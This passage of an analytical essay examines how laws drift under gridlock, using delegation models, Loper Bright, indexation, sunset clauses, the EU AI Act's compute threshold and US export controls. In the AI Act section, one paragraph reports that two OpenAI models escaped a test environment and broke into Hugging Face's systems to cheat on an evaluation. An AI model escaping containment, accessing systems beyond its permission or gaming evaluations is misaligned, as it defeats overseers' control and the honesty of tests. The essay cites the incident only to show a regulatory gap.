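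Legislators cannot credibly promise to reverse the shock themselves, but an agency that already has the power to do so doesn't need the vote of the pivot who gains from the shock. If the shock is upward, the agency lowers the policy to −0.5. The right pivot would now like to take the power back and let the outcome rise, but she needs the left pivot's consent and won't get it. The voting rule that keeps legislators from making a credible promise therefore also protects the agency. In Andrews's (2015) interview, *Cheer Up, Americans! Gridlock and Bureaucrats Actually Improve Our Politics*, Callander says that politicians who disagree about whether the top tax rate should be 33 or 39 percent can still agree that they want to smooth the effect of taxes as the economy rises and falls.

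With a shock of 0.5, both pivots will grant the agency full control only if its ideal outcome is within about 0.06 of the center, 0. If the agency were at 0.1, the left pivot would lose more from its position than she would gain from the steadier outcome. With a shock of 1, the limit rises to about 0.22, so legislators will trust a less centrist agency when they expect larger changes.

The bargain also depends on legislators not knowing whom the change will favor. Suppose the shock is certain to be +0.5. Without delegation, the right pivot's loss next period will be only 0.25, while a centrist agency would keep it at 1, so she refuses to delegate. She would also refuse whenever she put the chance of an upward shock above 62.5 percent. She would accept an agency that held the outcome at 0.25 in both periods, which would lower each legislator's total loss by 0.125, but that agency would let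 half of the drift stand. Legislators should therefore find it easier to delegate against business cycles than against inflation, because inflation moves in one direction and the people who gain from it can tell in advance that they will.

Even when all sides could gain from delegation, they may not share the gain. Suppose the law now produces an outcome of 0.5, and an agency whose ideal is also 0.5 would keep it there. The median legislator writes the bill and can cap the policy the agency may set at about 0.63. The agency can still cancel an upward shock, but after a downward shock it would have to set policy at 1 to keep the outcome at 0.5. The cap prevents this, so the outcome falls to 0.13, close to what the median legislator wants. The table gives each legislator's expected loss over both periods.

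| Arrangement | Left pivot | Median | Right pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delegation | 4.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Unrestricted agency at 0.5 | 4.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Same agency with the median's ceiling | 4.02 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Unrestricted agency at 0.39 | 3.85 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

The ceiling leaves the right pivot exactly as well off as she would be without delegation, so she has no reason to vote against it. The left pivot and the median take her share of the benefit. Callander and Krehbiel describe this as a winning coalition extracting a surplus from the losing one. The ceiling is also wasteful, because the outcome fluctuates again. An unrestricted agency at 0.39 would be better for the left pivot and the median, and no worse for the right pivot.

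In the model, the agency's ideal never changes. That assumption has fit American agencies less well since June 29, 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. The president may now remove the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). If a change of president can move the agency's target to 0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, each legislator in the first example expects the same loss next period with delegation as without it. Delegation then only replaces uncertainty about the world with uncertainty about elections, and gridlock would still stop the legislature from taking the power back.

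### What American courts let agencies update

An agency that wants to apply an old statute to a new problem often has to reinterpret the statute. Under the 1984 *Chevron* decision, courts had to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if the reading was permissible, even when the judges would have read it differently. An agency could therefore move from one permissible reading to another as conditions changed. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* by 6 votes to 2 on June 28, 2024. Courts must now use independent judgment and may not defer to an agency just because a statute is ambiguous, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*.

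In the notation E = f(R, A, C), *Chevron* let an agency change A while R stayed fixed. *Loper Bright* requires courts to find the single best reading of R, which leaves less room to change A when C changes. The decision should turn some cases of conversion into cases of drift. An important exception is when the best reading of a statute is that Congress gave the agency discretion, for example by telling it to act when regulation is "appropriate and necessary". A court then checks only whether the agency stayed within the limits and acted reasonably.

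Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, examined 91 lower-court decisions from the first 14 months after the ruling. Courts accepted the agency's reading in 52 of them (57 percent), compared with more than 70 percent in studies of the *Chevron* years. The results varied widely with how a court classified the statute.

| How the court read the statute | Cases | Agency wins |
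|---|---|---|
| An earlier *Chevron*-era ruling settled the meaning | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| The words were unambiguous | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| The words were ambiguous but gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| The words were ambiguous and the court chose the best reading | 49 | 27 (55%) |

Goodwin and Holm wrote for the Center for Progressive Reform, which favors stronger regulation, but the Center's opponents don't dispute that agencies are losing more often. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) presents the ruling as a way to correct agencies that had exceeded their statutory authority. New regulations, the usual way for an agency to update policy, did much worse in court than agency decisions in general. Craig (2025) found that lower federal courts struck down almost 84 percent of the new regulations they reviewed in the early months after the ruling,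 although many would have been vulnerable under the old doctrine too.

These figures do not show how many updates the ruling has prevented. In *Deference Realities*, Stiglitz (2026) used language models to classify outcomes in about 500,000 published federal cases going back to 1875, and found no consistent link between how much deference the law required and how often agencies won. One possible reason is that agencies attempt bolder readings when they expect deference and safer ones when they don't. The number of updates could then fall without changing the agencies' win rate, because court records don't include updates that agencies never attempt.

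Some evidence also suggests that *Loper Bright* has had a limited effect. Bressman and Stack (2025), in *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright*, studied two decades of regulations that the federal appeals court in Washington had upheld under *Chevron*, and found that agencies seldom reversed the interpretations of statutes behind them. This weakens the Supreme Court's complaint that agencies kept changing the law, and suggests that agencies had rarely used one of the freedoms they lost. In health care, commentators had predicted a rush of lawsuits, but *Loper Bright* has not yet substantially unsettled the field, according to *Healthcare Law in the First Year After Loper Bright*.

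A second limit is the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have "clear congressional authorization" for a step of extraordinary economic or political significance. Courts are especially suspicious when an agency finds a sweeping new power in an old statute. But an agency often has to do this when Congress is gridlocked and a large problem arises that the statute's drafters did not foresee.

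The Supreme Court considered the major questions doctrine in February 2026, when it struck down tariffs that President Trump had imposed under a 1977 emergency powers act. Six justices agreed that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. But only three of them relied on the doctrine, while the other three thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026). The doctrine's reach is therefore still uncertain.

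The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has cited both limits as reasons to give up its power over greenhouse gases. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that these gases are "air pollutants" under the Clean Air Act, and in 2009 the EPA found that they endanger public health and welfare. Nearly all climate regulation under the act rested on that finding. The agency revoked it on February 12, 2026 (Daly 2026, *Trump's EPA revokes scientific finding that underpinned US fight against climate change*). An EPA fact sheet (2026) lists *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine among the legal changes since 2007. The agency argues that it must follow the statute's fixed, best meaning and that Congress never clearly authorized it to address global climate change (Beveridge & Diamond, *EPA Strikes at the Roots of Federal GHG Regulations*). It also reads the section on vehicle emissions as covering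 only pollution with local or regional effects (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program 2026, *Eliminating the Foundation*).

*Loper Bright* could hurt the EPA here, because courts no longer have to defer to its new reading of the law. The ruling limits agencies whether they want to make an update or withdraw one.

Congress can still give an agency discretion to keep a rule current by saying so explicitly in the statute. But many existing statutes date from the forty years when ambiguous wording was enough. Making the grant explicit now would require a formal revision, which the same veto players would have to approve.

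### Tying a number to an index

A formula can offset a shock without giving anyone discretion. For example, a payment tied to a price index changes when a statistical office publishes the new index. If legislators can measure the change they fear, they can write the correction into the law, and a pivot who later dislikes it cannot remove it alone. In the example with equally likely shocks of ±0.5, a clause that lowered or raised the policy by the size of the shock would give each legislator the same 0.25 as a centrist agency.

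The main risk of automatic adjustment is a wrong formula, because the error repeats with each adjustment. Congress made such an error in 1972, when it tied Social Security benefits to consumer prices. To protect people who had already retired, the law raised the percentages in the benefit formula along with prices. But the same percentages applied to the wages of people still working, which were already rising with inflation, so inflation raised their future benefits twice.

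Suppose the formula pays 40 percent of a worker's average wage, and prices and wages both rise by 10 percent. A current retiree's monthly benefit rises from $400 to $440, as Congress intended. For future retirees, the percentage also rises, from 40 to 44. Once a worker's record fully reflects the higher wages, an average wage of $1,000 has become $1,100, and 44 percent of that is $484. The new benefit is 21 percent higher than before, though prices rose by only 10 percent.

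The formula's designers expected low inflation and steadily rising real wages, and under those conditions it would have caused much less trouble. But the automatic increases began in 1975, in the middle of a decade of high inflation and weak wage growth. Benefits for new retirees rose faster than wages, and the program's reserves were on course to run out. The formula was meant to prevent drift, but it caused drift because it stayed fixed while its effects changed with the economy.

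Congress corrected Social Security's benefit formula in 1977. It held the formula's percentages constant, adjusted workers' past earnings for the growth of average wages, and kept raising benefits with prices once people became eligible. The correction took five years, which is quick by the standards of labor law or health care. The error threatened the program's finances, which worried both its defenders and its critics, so it was a case of policy decay rather than drift that one side wanted to preserve. The correction left workers born from 1917 to 1921 with smaller benefits than similar workers born slightly earlier, and they protested for years.

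The alternative minimum tax shows the effect of indexing one rule but not a related one. Congress created an early version of the tax in 1969 after learning that 155 high-income households had paid no federal income tax. The later version requires taxpayers to calculate what they owe under the ordinary rules and again under rules with fewer deductions, then pay the larger amount. Congress indexed the ordinary tax brackets to prices from 1985 but did not permanently index the exemption that kept most people out of the second calculation. As prices and incomes rose, a tax aimed at a few rich families reached the upper middle class.

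Inflation caused only part of the growth in the number of people who owed the alternative tax. Congress also cut ordinary tax rates in 2001 and 2003 without a lasting change to the alternative tax, so more people owed more under the alternative calculation than under the ordinary one. That part of the growth came from formal revision of a neighboring rule. Congress then passed a series of temporary increases in the exemption. Without another increase, the number of people who owed the tax for 2012 would have risen from about 4 million to about 30 million. Hardly anyone in Congress defended that result, but official forecasts counted on the revenue, which made a permanent repair look very expensive. Congress indexed the exemption in January 2013.

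Indexation works only for numbers. A price index cannot extend a labor law to independent contractors or determine which new treatments an insurer must cover. Legislators also have to choose what to track, and that choice is political. The 2017 US tax law, for example, tied the tax brackets to a price index that usually rises more slowly than the previous one, which gradually raises taxes without another vote. When no suitable index exists, a law can state a number and let an official body amend it, as the European Union's AI Act does for its computing threshold.

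### Broad standards and the courts

A legislature can also write a rule without numbers or lists. A law that requires drivers to take reasonable care does not mention headlights or phones, so a court can apply it to both. Courts can keep applying such a law to new conditions without changing its purpose, whereas a list of careless acts written in 1920 would have become outdated long ago.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that general law, such as the law of negligence, contract, fraud and crime, adapts to new technology better than statutes written for particular technologies. "Fraud is still fraud," he writes, whether the deceiver uses a letter or an AI system. Judges can extend these principles gradually, after seeing an actual dispute.

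Dickinson argues against technology-specific rules partly because legislators write them during the fear that tends to follow the first enthusiasm for a new technology. They have to guess how the technology will develop, and they lack the detailed local knowledge that a good rule would need. He adds that the largest companies have the most influence over the details and can best afford to comply. His example is a Mississippi law that requires social media platforms to verify users' ages. Bluesky, a small rival of the main platforms, stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon, another small rival, said it didn't have the means to comply.

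Specific rules are hard to revise. Dickinson draws on Thomas McGarity's work on "ossification", in which added procedures and legal risks make agencies reluctant to write new regulations. An agency may then rely on informal guidance or leave the old rule in place. A rule closely tailored to one technology therefore depends on updates that the agency has good reasons to avoid. Dickinson thinks legal change should be "rare, modest, and general".

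Dickinson's argument fits the evidence that policies with plain, specific wording tend to change through drift. But Dickinson gives less weight to the advantages of specific wording. If Congress had required employers to pay "a fair wage" in 1938, inflation would not have eroded the requirement. But employers could not have known from the statute how much to pay, and an underpaid worker would have needed a lawyer to find out how much they were owed.

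The usual reply to arguments like Dickinson's is that courts act late and case by case. A court can do nothing until someone sues, normally after someone has been hurt. The injured person has to know who caused the harm, prove it, and find the money to sue. A judgment binds the parties, but other courts may disagree until a higher court settles the question. If a practice costs each of a million people ten dollars, perhaps none of them will sue on their own.

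Even cases of national importance take a long time. Lower courts held the 2025 tariffs unlawful, but the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court ruled, more than a year after Trump announced the first of them. According to Mondaq's *Trump's EPA Abandons Climate Action*, the first decision on the EPA's repeal will probably come in 2027, and the final one may not come until 2028. Slow litigation, like slow legislation, does more harm when conditions change quickly.

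Open-ended wording also lets judges change a law's purpose, as they did when they used the Sherman Act against unions. Dickinson's argument is strongest when a new technology causes a familiar kind of harm and the person harmed can identify the wrongdoer. It is weaker when many people share the harm, when its cause is hard to trace, or when no later payment could repair it.

### Making a law expire

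A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. People who like the current effects of a permanent law can keep it unchanged by blocking every bill to change it, but if the law has a sunset clause, they have to pass a bill to renew it. The clause's effect on drift depends on what would happen if the law expired.

Suppose drift has left the outcome stuck at 0.6, between a median at 0 and a right pivot at 1, and the law now expires.

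| Outcome if the law lapses | What the legislature does | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Passes a new law on the median's terms | 0 |
| 1.2 | Passes a new law that the right pivot will barely accept | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | Passes nothing | 0.9 |
| −0.9 | Passes nothing | −0.9 |

Expiry helps the median in the first case because having no law would be so bad for the right pivot that she accepts almost anything. In the second and third cases, the median would have done better with the old law, even though it had drifted. A sunset clause therefore reopens bargaining but corrects drift reliably only when a lapse would be very bad for everyone who can block a renewal.

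Parts of the government close if annual spending bills fail. Ryan and Minkoff argue in *Legislative Gridlock and Policymaking Through the Appropriations Process* that legislators use these bills to make policy during gridlock because of this "extreme reversion point". American farm law contains a similar threat. Each farm bill suspends a permanent 1949 statute, and the old support prices return if the bill lapses. In 2012 that would have obliged the government to buy dairy products at roughly twice the market price for milk. Congress extended the farm bill in the same January 2013 act that indexed the alternative minimum tax to inflation. The expiry of earlier tax cuts had forced the parties to negotiate that act, and so helped end the drift in the alternative minimum tax.

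A law can lapse even when both sides value it. Legislators may hold out for better terms, run out of time, or fail to overcome a single objection. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to renew a program that protected chemical plants against terrorist attacks. One senator objected to passing the renewal quickly, and the program expired that month. Federal inspectors lost their authority over thousands of sites.

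Renewing a law that has a sunset clause does not guarantee that it is updated. A legislature short of time may extend the old text for another year, which preserves the drift and keeps everyone uncertain. Expiry also favors the agenda setter. In Callander and Martin's model, the agenda setter had to wait for decay to make the voter accept his terms, but under a sunset clause the voter faces losing the whole law on a known date.

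### What easier updating costs

A rule that changes easily is harder to plan around. In *Flexibility or Stability?*, Judd and Rothenberg examine a proposal to let American presidents send bills to Congress for a simple majority vote without amendments. They compare it with a system in which a minority of legislators can block change. In their model, citizens invest in the first period and earn the return in the second, and the investment becomes more costly if policy has changed in between.

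They first give the president every advantage. She wants exactly what citizens want and always matches policy to conditions, while the legislature under the blocking system keeps policy at the median's ideal. With a strong president, citizens invest

c = β / (2κ[1 + (1 − α)d²]),

where β is the return on investment, κ its basic cost, α the probability that the best policy stays the same, and d the distance between the two policies that might be best. With gridlock, policy never moves and they invest β / 2κ. If α is one-half and d is 1, investment is a third lower under the strong president, even though she never makes a mistake.

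Whether citizens are worse off depends on how much their investment is worth. Suppose the best policy is either 0.5 or −0.5 and gridlock holds policy at 0. Citizens then lose 0.25 because the policy is never the best one. They still prefer gridlock if their investment would be worth more than 0.75 under stable rules, because a third of that value is more than 0.25. If investment yields nothing, or conditions never change, the strong president is always at least as good.

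The result applies less directly to drift, because Judd and Rothenberg assume that investors want the policy itself to stay the same. Some do, such as a company that built a power plant to meet a particular emissions limit and loses money if the limit changes. But a worker saving for retirement cares what a pension will buy, so she is at risk if the rule doesn't change. An agency or formula that adjusts policy to hold its effects steady could make her more willing to plan.

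Gridlock can also affect which tools legislators choose. Governments often use methods that economists of all persuasions consider wasteful, such as detailed technology rules instead of a pollution tax. In *Gridlock and inefficient policy instruments*, Austen-Smith, Dziuda and colleagues (2019) show that a wasteful policy can appeal to legislators because it is easier to repeal.

Suppose two parties must both agree to any change, and a crisis will last for one period. An efficient measure would give the keen party 5 during the crisis and 1 afterwards. The cautious party would gain 3 during the crisis and lose 4 afterwards. A wasteful version would leave each party 2 worse off in each period. If they adopt the efficient measure, the keen party will veto its repeal after the crisis, because it still gains 1. The cautious party would end up with 3 − 4 = −1, so it refuses at the start. Under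 the wasteful measure, the keen party would lose 1 after the crisis, so both parties would then agree to repeal it. The cautious party would gain 1 overall and the keen party 3, so both do better than they would without the wasteful option.

The theory predicts wasteful measures mainly when conditions are volatile and the parties are moderately far apart. Parties that nearly agree can trust each other to repeal an efficient measure, while parties very far apart will not agree to repeal either an efficient measure or a wasteful one. Austen-Smith and colleagues suggest that some Republicans may have blocked a carbon tax under President Obama because they expected regulations to be easier to undo. They quote the conservative commentator Jim Manzi, who feared that a carbon tax would be "a one-way door". The EPA's later reversals are consistent with this explanation but don't show that legislators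 had planned for them.

An expiry date could in principle reassure the cautious party without the waste, because an efficient measure that ended with the crisis would give that party 3 instead of 1. But the parties would have to know when the crisis will end. Governments that protect a young industry from foreign competition, for example, cannot tell in advance when the industry will no longer need help.

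## Laws overtaken by AI

The European Union's AI Act contains a fixed number and several ways of updating it, so it is a useful test of how well such updating works when technology changes quickly. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in 2021. During the negotiations, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added a chapter on general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, according to *AI Act*, a briefing from the Parliament's research service. The law entered into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages until August 2028.

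### What the AI Act presumes about large models

Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have extra duties under the Act. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model enters this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", judged with technical tools and benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating point operations (FLOP). A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers, and the total used in training is the model's training compute.

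A provider whose model crosses the threshold can still contest the classification by showing that the model, given what it can do, poses no systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

Under the EU AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of models in the systemic-risk class must also evaluate them, report serious incidents and keep them secure. The risks they must address include harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and request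 access to models. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

The AI Act's 10^25 threshold is a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are harder to measure. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and risk. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The standard in that definition therefore rises whenever someone releases a more advanced model, even though the 10^25 threshold doesn't change.

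### How fast the line moves

In 2023, when negotiators agreed on the Act, the largest model was Google's Gemini Ultra, trained with an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the threshold. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, used about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or 46 times the threshold.

Training compute for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year over the past decade. If it grows 4.5 times a year, a fixed compute threshold halves relative to the largest model's training compute every five and a half months. By contrast, the veterans' payment in the opening example takes more than 23 years to lose half its value.

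*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models different thresholds would capture. It compares fixed thresholds with a relative one, which covers every model whose training run is at least a tenth the size of the largest so far.

| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 in total by the end of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
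| Above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 in total by the end of 2028 | 45 to 148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest | | 14 to 16 a year | 6 to 35 a year |

The first two rows are running totals and the last is a yearly count, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Fifteen models a year for four years makes 60. But the yearly number of models above a fixed threshold keeps rising, while the number above the relative threshold hardly changes.

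A simplified version of the forecast shows why. Let M be the training compute of the year's largest model, and s its share of all the compute that goes into training that year's models. Suppose that models up to half the size of the largest use half of the total, models up to a tenth of its size use a tenth, and so on. This is close to the pattern that Kumar and Manning found for 2017 to 2023. The number of new models above a line F is then

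n = (1/s) × ln(M/F).

With a relative line, M/F is always 10, so n depends only on s, whereas with a fixed line n rises every year that M does. In the table, s is 0.15, the largest model starts at 50 times the EU's line, and compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, the median rate in the forecast.

| Year | Largest model, as a multiple of 10^25 | New models above 10^25 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
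|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 26 | 15 |
| 2 | 205 | 35 | 15 |
| 3 | 841 | 45 | 15 |
| 4 | 3,446 | 54 | 15 |

All of the growth in the third column comes from models less than a tenth the size of that year's largest. The Act's definition requires a model to match the most advanced models, and these smaller ones are the least likely to do so.

The last column is steady partly by assumption. If more companies trained models near the frontier, each would account for a smaller share of the total. At s = 0.05, the relative line would cover 46 models a year instead of 15. A relative line also makes planning harder, because a company's legal duties would depend on what its largest rival had just trained.

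Actual counts are less certain than the table of forecasts suggests, because many developers do not publish their training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP through mid-2025, but rates only nine of those estimates as high-precision and ten as speculative. It names another 22 models that are probably below the threshold but that it cannot rule out. When Epoch inferred compute from test scores for models whose true figure it knew, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put a model near the threshold on the wrong side of it.

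Raising the threshold tenfold would only delay the problem. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Its scenarios for 2030 ranged from 61, if investment stalled, to 528, if it boomed.

None of these figures is a count of the models that the Act regulates. Some developers never offer their models in Europe, and providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. But a company that substantially modifies someone else's model may take on duties of its own, which would add to the total.

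### One number, two kinds of error

The same fixed threshold can also miss models that lawmakers would have wanted to cover. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability each year, then two years later another developer could match GPT-4 with about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is half the threshold, so the Act's presumption would not apply to the second model.

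According to a statement quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, many models have probably passed the threshold, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has shown that developers can reach frontier capabilities with less compute.

Computation at the time of use further weakens the link between training compute and capability. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, work through many intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, describes large gains from this technique on difficult problems in mathematics, programming and science. The threshold counts only training compute, so a developer can improve a model's answers a great deal without moving any closer to 10^25. Epoch AI tried to infer the training compute of reasoning models from their test scores, but gave up because of the same difficulty.

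The seriousness of this second error depends on the baseline, as it did with the minimum wage. Under the Act's own definition, a new model that merely equals GPT-4 no longer has high-impact capabilities, so nothing is lost if the law doesn't cover it, but a cheap model that equals the current leaders does have them. Someone who worries about fixed dangers, such as help with a cyberattack, will judge differently, because if a model with a certain skill was dangerous in 2023, it is still dangerous when twenty more companies can afford to build one.

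Moving the compute threshold corrects one error but worsens the other. Epoch AI gives numerical estimates of training compute for 25 of its 33 models, and 23 of those would fall below a threshold of 10^26 operations. Those 23 include GPT-4.5, which was OpenAI's largest model at its release.

The Act's other provisions can handle individual cases. A provider can rebut the presumption for a large but ordinary model, and the Commission can designate a small but capable one, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. But each decision takes expert time. Stan puts the evaluation unit's staff at 36, about one for each model on Epoch's list. With the same staff and the median forecast of 165 models, each person would have nearly five to follow. The factory inspectors faced the same problem, though their industry only doubled.

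### A power the Commission has been slow to use

Gridlock cannot explain why the threshold has stayed the same. Article 51(3) directs the Commission to amend it "when necessary" to keep up with the state of the art, for example as algorithms improve and hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a measure it adopts alone under powers granted by the law. The measure takes effect unless a majority in Parliament or the Council votes against it within a few months. Amending the Act itself requires both to vote in favor.

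Before the duties began, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to relieve local firms, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The Commission planned to brief national governments on the update that September. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, proposed raising the threshold to 10^26. By Epoch's estimates, that would have put both models from the French company Mistral on Epoch's list below the threshold.

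*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed itself in April 2026. Bertuzzi expected tens more models to pass the threshold in the following months. The official consolidated text of July 27, 2026, a week before enforcement began, still set the threshold at 10^25 and showed no amendment to the article.

This is drift in the broad sense, and it belongs with the awkward cases in which an agency could update a rule and doesn't. Hacker and Pierson's narrow definition fits less well because, although the Commission knew about the problem and had a specific alternative, there is little sign that a minority forced it to wait. Bertuzzi presents the issue as a conflict between adaptability and legal predictability, and the Commission may also have hesitated to loosen a rule it had never enforced. Delay burdens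 mid-sized developers, who have to comply or argue that the rule shouldn't apply to them. It matters much less to the largest companies, whose models would exceed any threshold proposed so far.

So far the drift is visible in the number of models but not in enforcement. The Commission has had the power to fine these providers only since August 2026. There are still only projections of whether the growing number of models will overwhelm the AI Office or rebuttals and designations will keep the task manageable.

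### What European lawmakers changed in 2026

While the Commission left the threshold alone, Parliament and the Council amended other parts of the Act. Most of the duties for "high-risk" systems, which are used in areas such as hiring, education, policing, migration and access to essential services, were due to begin on August 2, 2026. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and Parliament and the Council reached a deal in May 2026 and adopted it by the end of June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The amending regulation, which was meant to move the August deadline, entered into force six days before it, on July 27, according to the law firm Cobalt.

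| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and policing | Duties from August 2026 | Duties from December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as machinery | Duties from August 2027 | Duties from August 2028 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Firms must ensure a sufficient level | Firms must support its development |
| AI that generates sexual images of children, or of adults without consent | No specific ban | Ban from December 2026 |
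| Systems built on a model from the same corporate group | AI Office in charge only if one provider developed both | AI Office in charge across the group, with exceptions |
| Systemic-risk threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |

These changes are formal revisions. The whole process took about nine months, which the Future of Privacy Forum calls swift. If training compute kept growing at 4.5 times a year, the largest training runs tripled in size over the same period.

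Lawmakers changed the deadline because the standards and authorities needed for the old one were not ready. Companies were supposed to use technical standards to show compliance. The Commission requested these from the European standards bodies in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Many national governments were also late in appointing authorities to supervise the rules. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites both delays as reasons compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The first standard appeared in October 2026, more than three years after the request, and the others were still in preparation.

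The approaching date worked much like a sunset clause, except that without a deal the rules would start rather than expire. Companies would have faced duties with no agreed way to meet them, and many countries would have had no authority to enforce them. Few on any side wanted that. Callander and Martin's model of decay predicts agreement in such conditions, and predicts that whoever writes the bill will attach other changes to the repair. The Commission, which was pursuing a simplification program, obtained a softer duty on staff knowledge and a larger role for its own AI Office. But the amendments were a compromise among three institutions, so the model is only a rough guide to who won what.

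The new ban is better evidence that a legislature can respond to a new technology. Apps that turn ordinary photographs into nude images had spread since the Act's adoption. The Act requires the Commission to review the list of prohibited practices regularly, and its May 2026 review identified the gap. Lawmakers closed it in the same package. The harm was easy to recognize, and hardly anyone would defend it in public.

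EU lawmakers found it easier to agree on a delay than on changes to the AI Act's substance. The Future of Privacy Forum observes that the core obligations survived intact. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that Brussels delayed the obligations without fixing this. People who want strong protection object to the delay itself, because it lets employers and officials use AI to screen applicants for sixteen more months without the duties set out in the 2024 law. For an applicant, the result resembles drift, since AI spreads through hiring while the protection does not yet apply. Unlike with drift, voters can find out who decided on the delay and when.

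Postponing a rule also doesn't help when its categories no longer match the problem. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), which summarizes New York Times reporting, it was unclear how the Act applied to the incident because it generally exempts testing before a model's release. That exemption made sense if the danger came from products on the market, but makes less sense when a model can do damage during its own tests. The legislature had finished voting on its amendments a few weeks earlier, and raising or lowering the compute threshold would not have helped.

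### American controls without an AI statute

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An October 2026 article on the legal site Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes these measures together as licensing in practice.

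The use of export controls is best classified as conversion. Congress created those powers to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers. In June, officials used them to decide whether an American company could keep offering its newest product. If the measure was aimed at foreign users, officials were arguably just applying an old rule to a new product, since export controls are meant to keep dangerous technology out of foreign hands. That argument is weaker if the aim was to review a model before anyone could use it. The executive order is closer to layering, although a developer deciding whether to volunteer will remember what happened to Anthropic.

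Conversion was fast. The government imposed and lifted the restriction within nineteen days, while the EU needed nine months to move a date. But conversion left the decision to a few officials, with no published standard for what makes a model too dangerous to release. A later administration could use the same power more harshly or not at all. A court could also find that the statute does not authorize such a restriction, as the Supreme Court did with the emergency tariffs in February.

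Congress may now try to write such a standard. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis in the newsletter Transformer, judged that this made strong AI legislation much more likely, although it would still need Trump's signature. In Tsebelis's terms, the election replaced the agenda setters in Congress but left the president's veto in place. Conversion has probably made a bargain harder, because a president who already controls releases through existing powers has less to gain from a statute and may lose some freedom if it sets conditions. The default if no bill passes has moved closer to what the president wants, without a vote in Congress.

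### Taxes on wages

AI could also change the effects of laws that have nothing to do with technology. Most rich countries pay for pensions, health care or unemployment benefits partly through taxes on wages. These taxes bring in about a quarter of all tax revenue on average across OECD countries, which are mostly wealthy. In the United States, payroll taxes supplied about a third of federal revenue in the 2025 fiscal year, and most of that money goes to Social Security and Medicare.

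A wage tax is a percentage, so inflation does not erode it as it erodes a fixed sum. Its yield depends instead on how much of the country's income people earn as wages:

revenue = t × c × w × Y,

where t is the tax rate, c the fraction of wages that is taxable, w the share of wages in national income, and Y national income. The legislature sets t directly. Economic change can move the other three without any vote.

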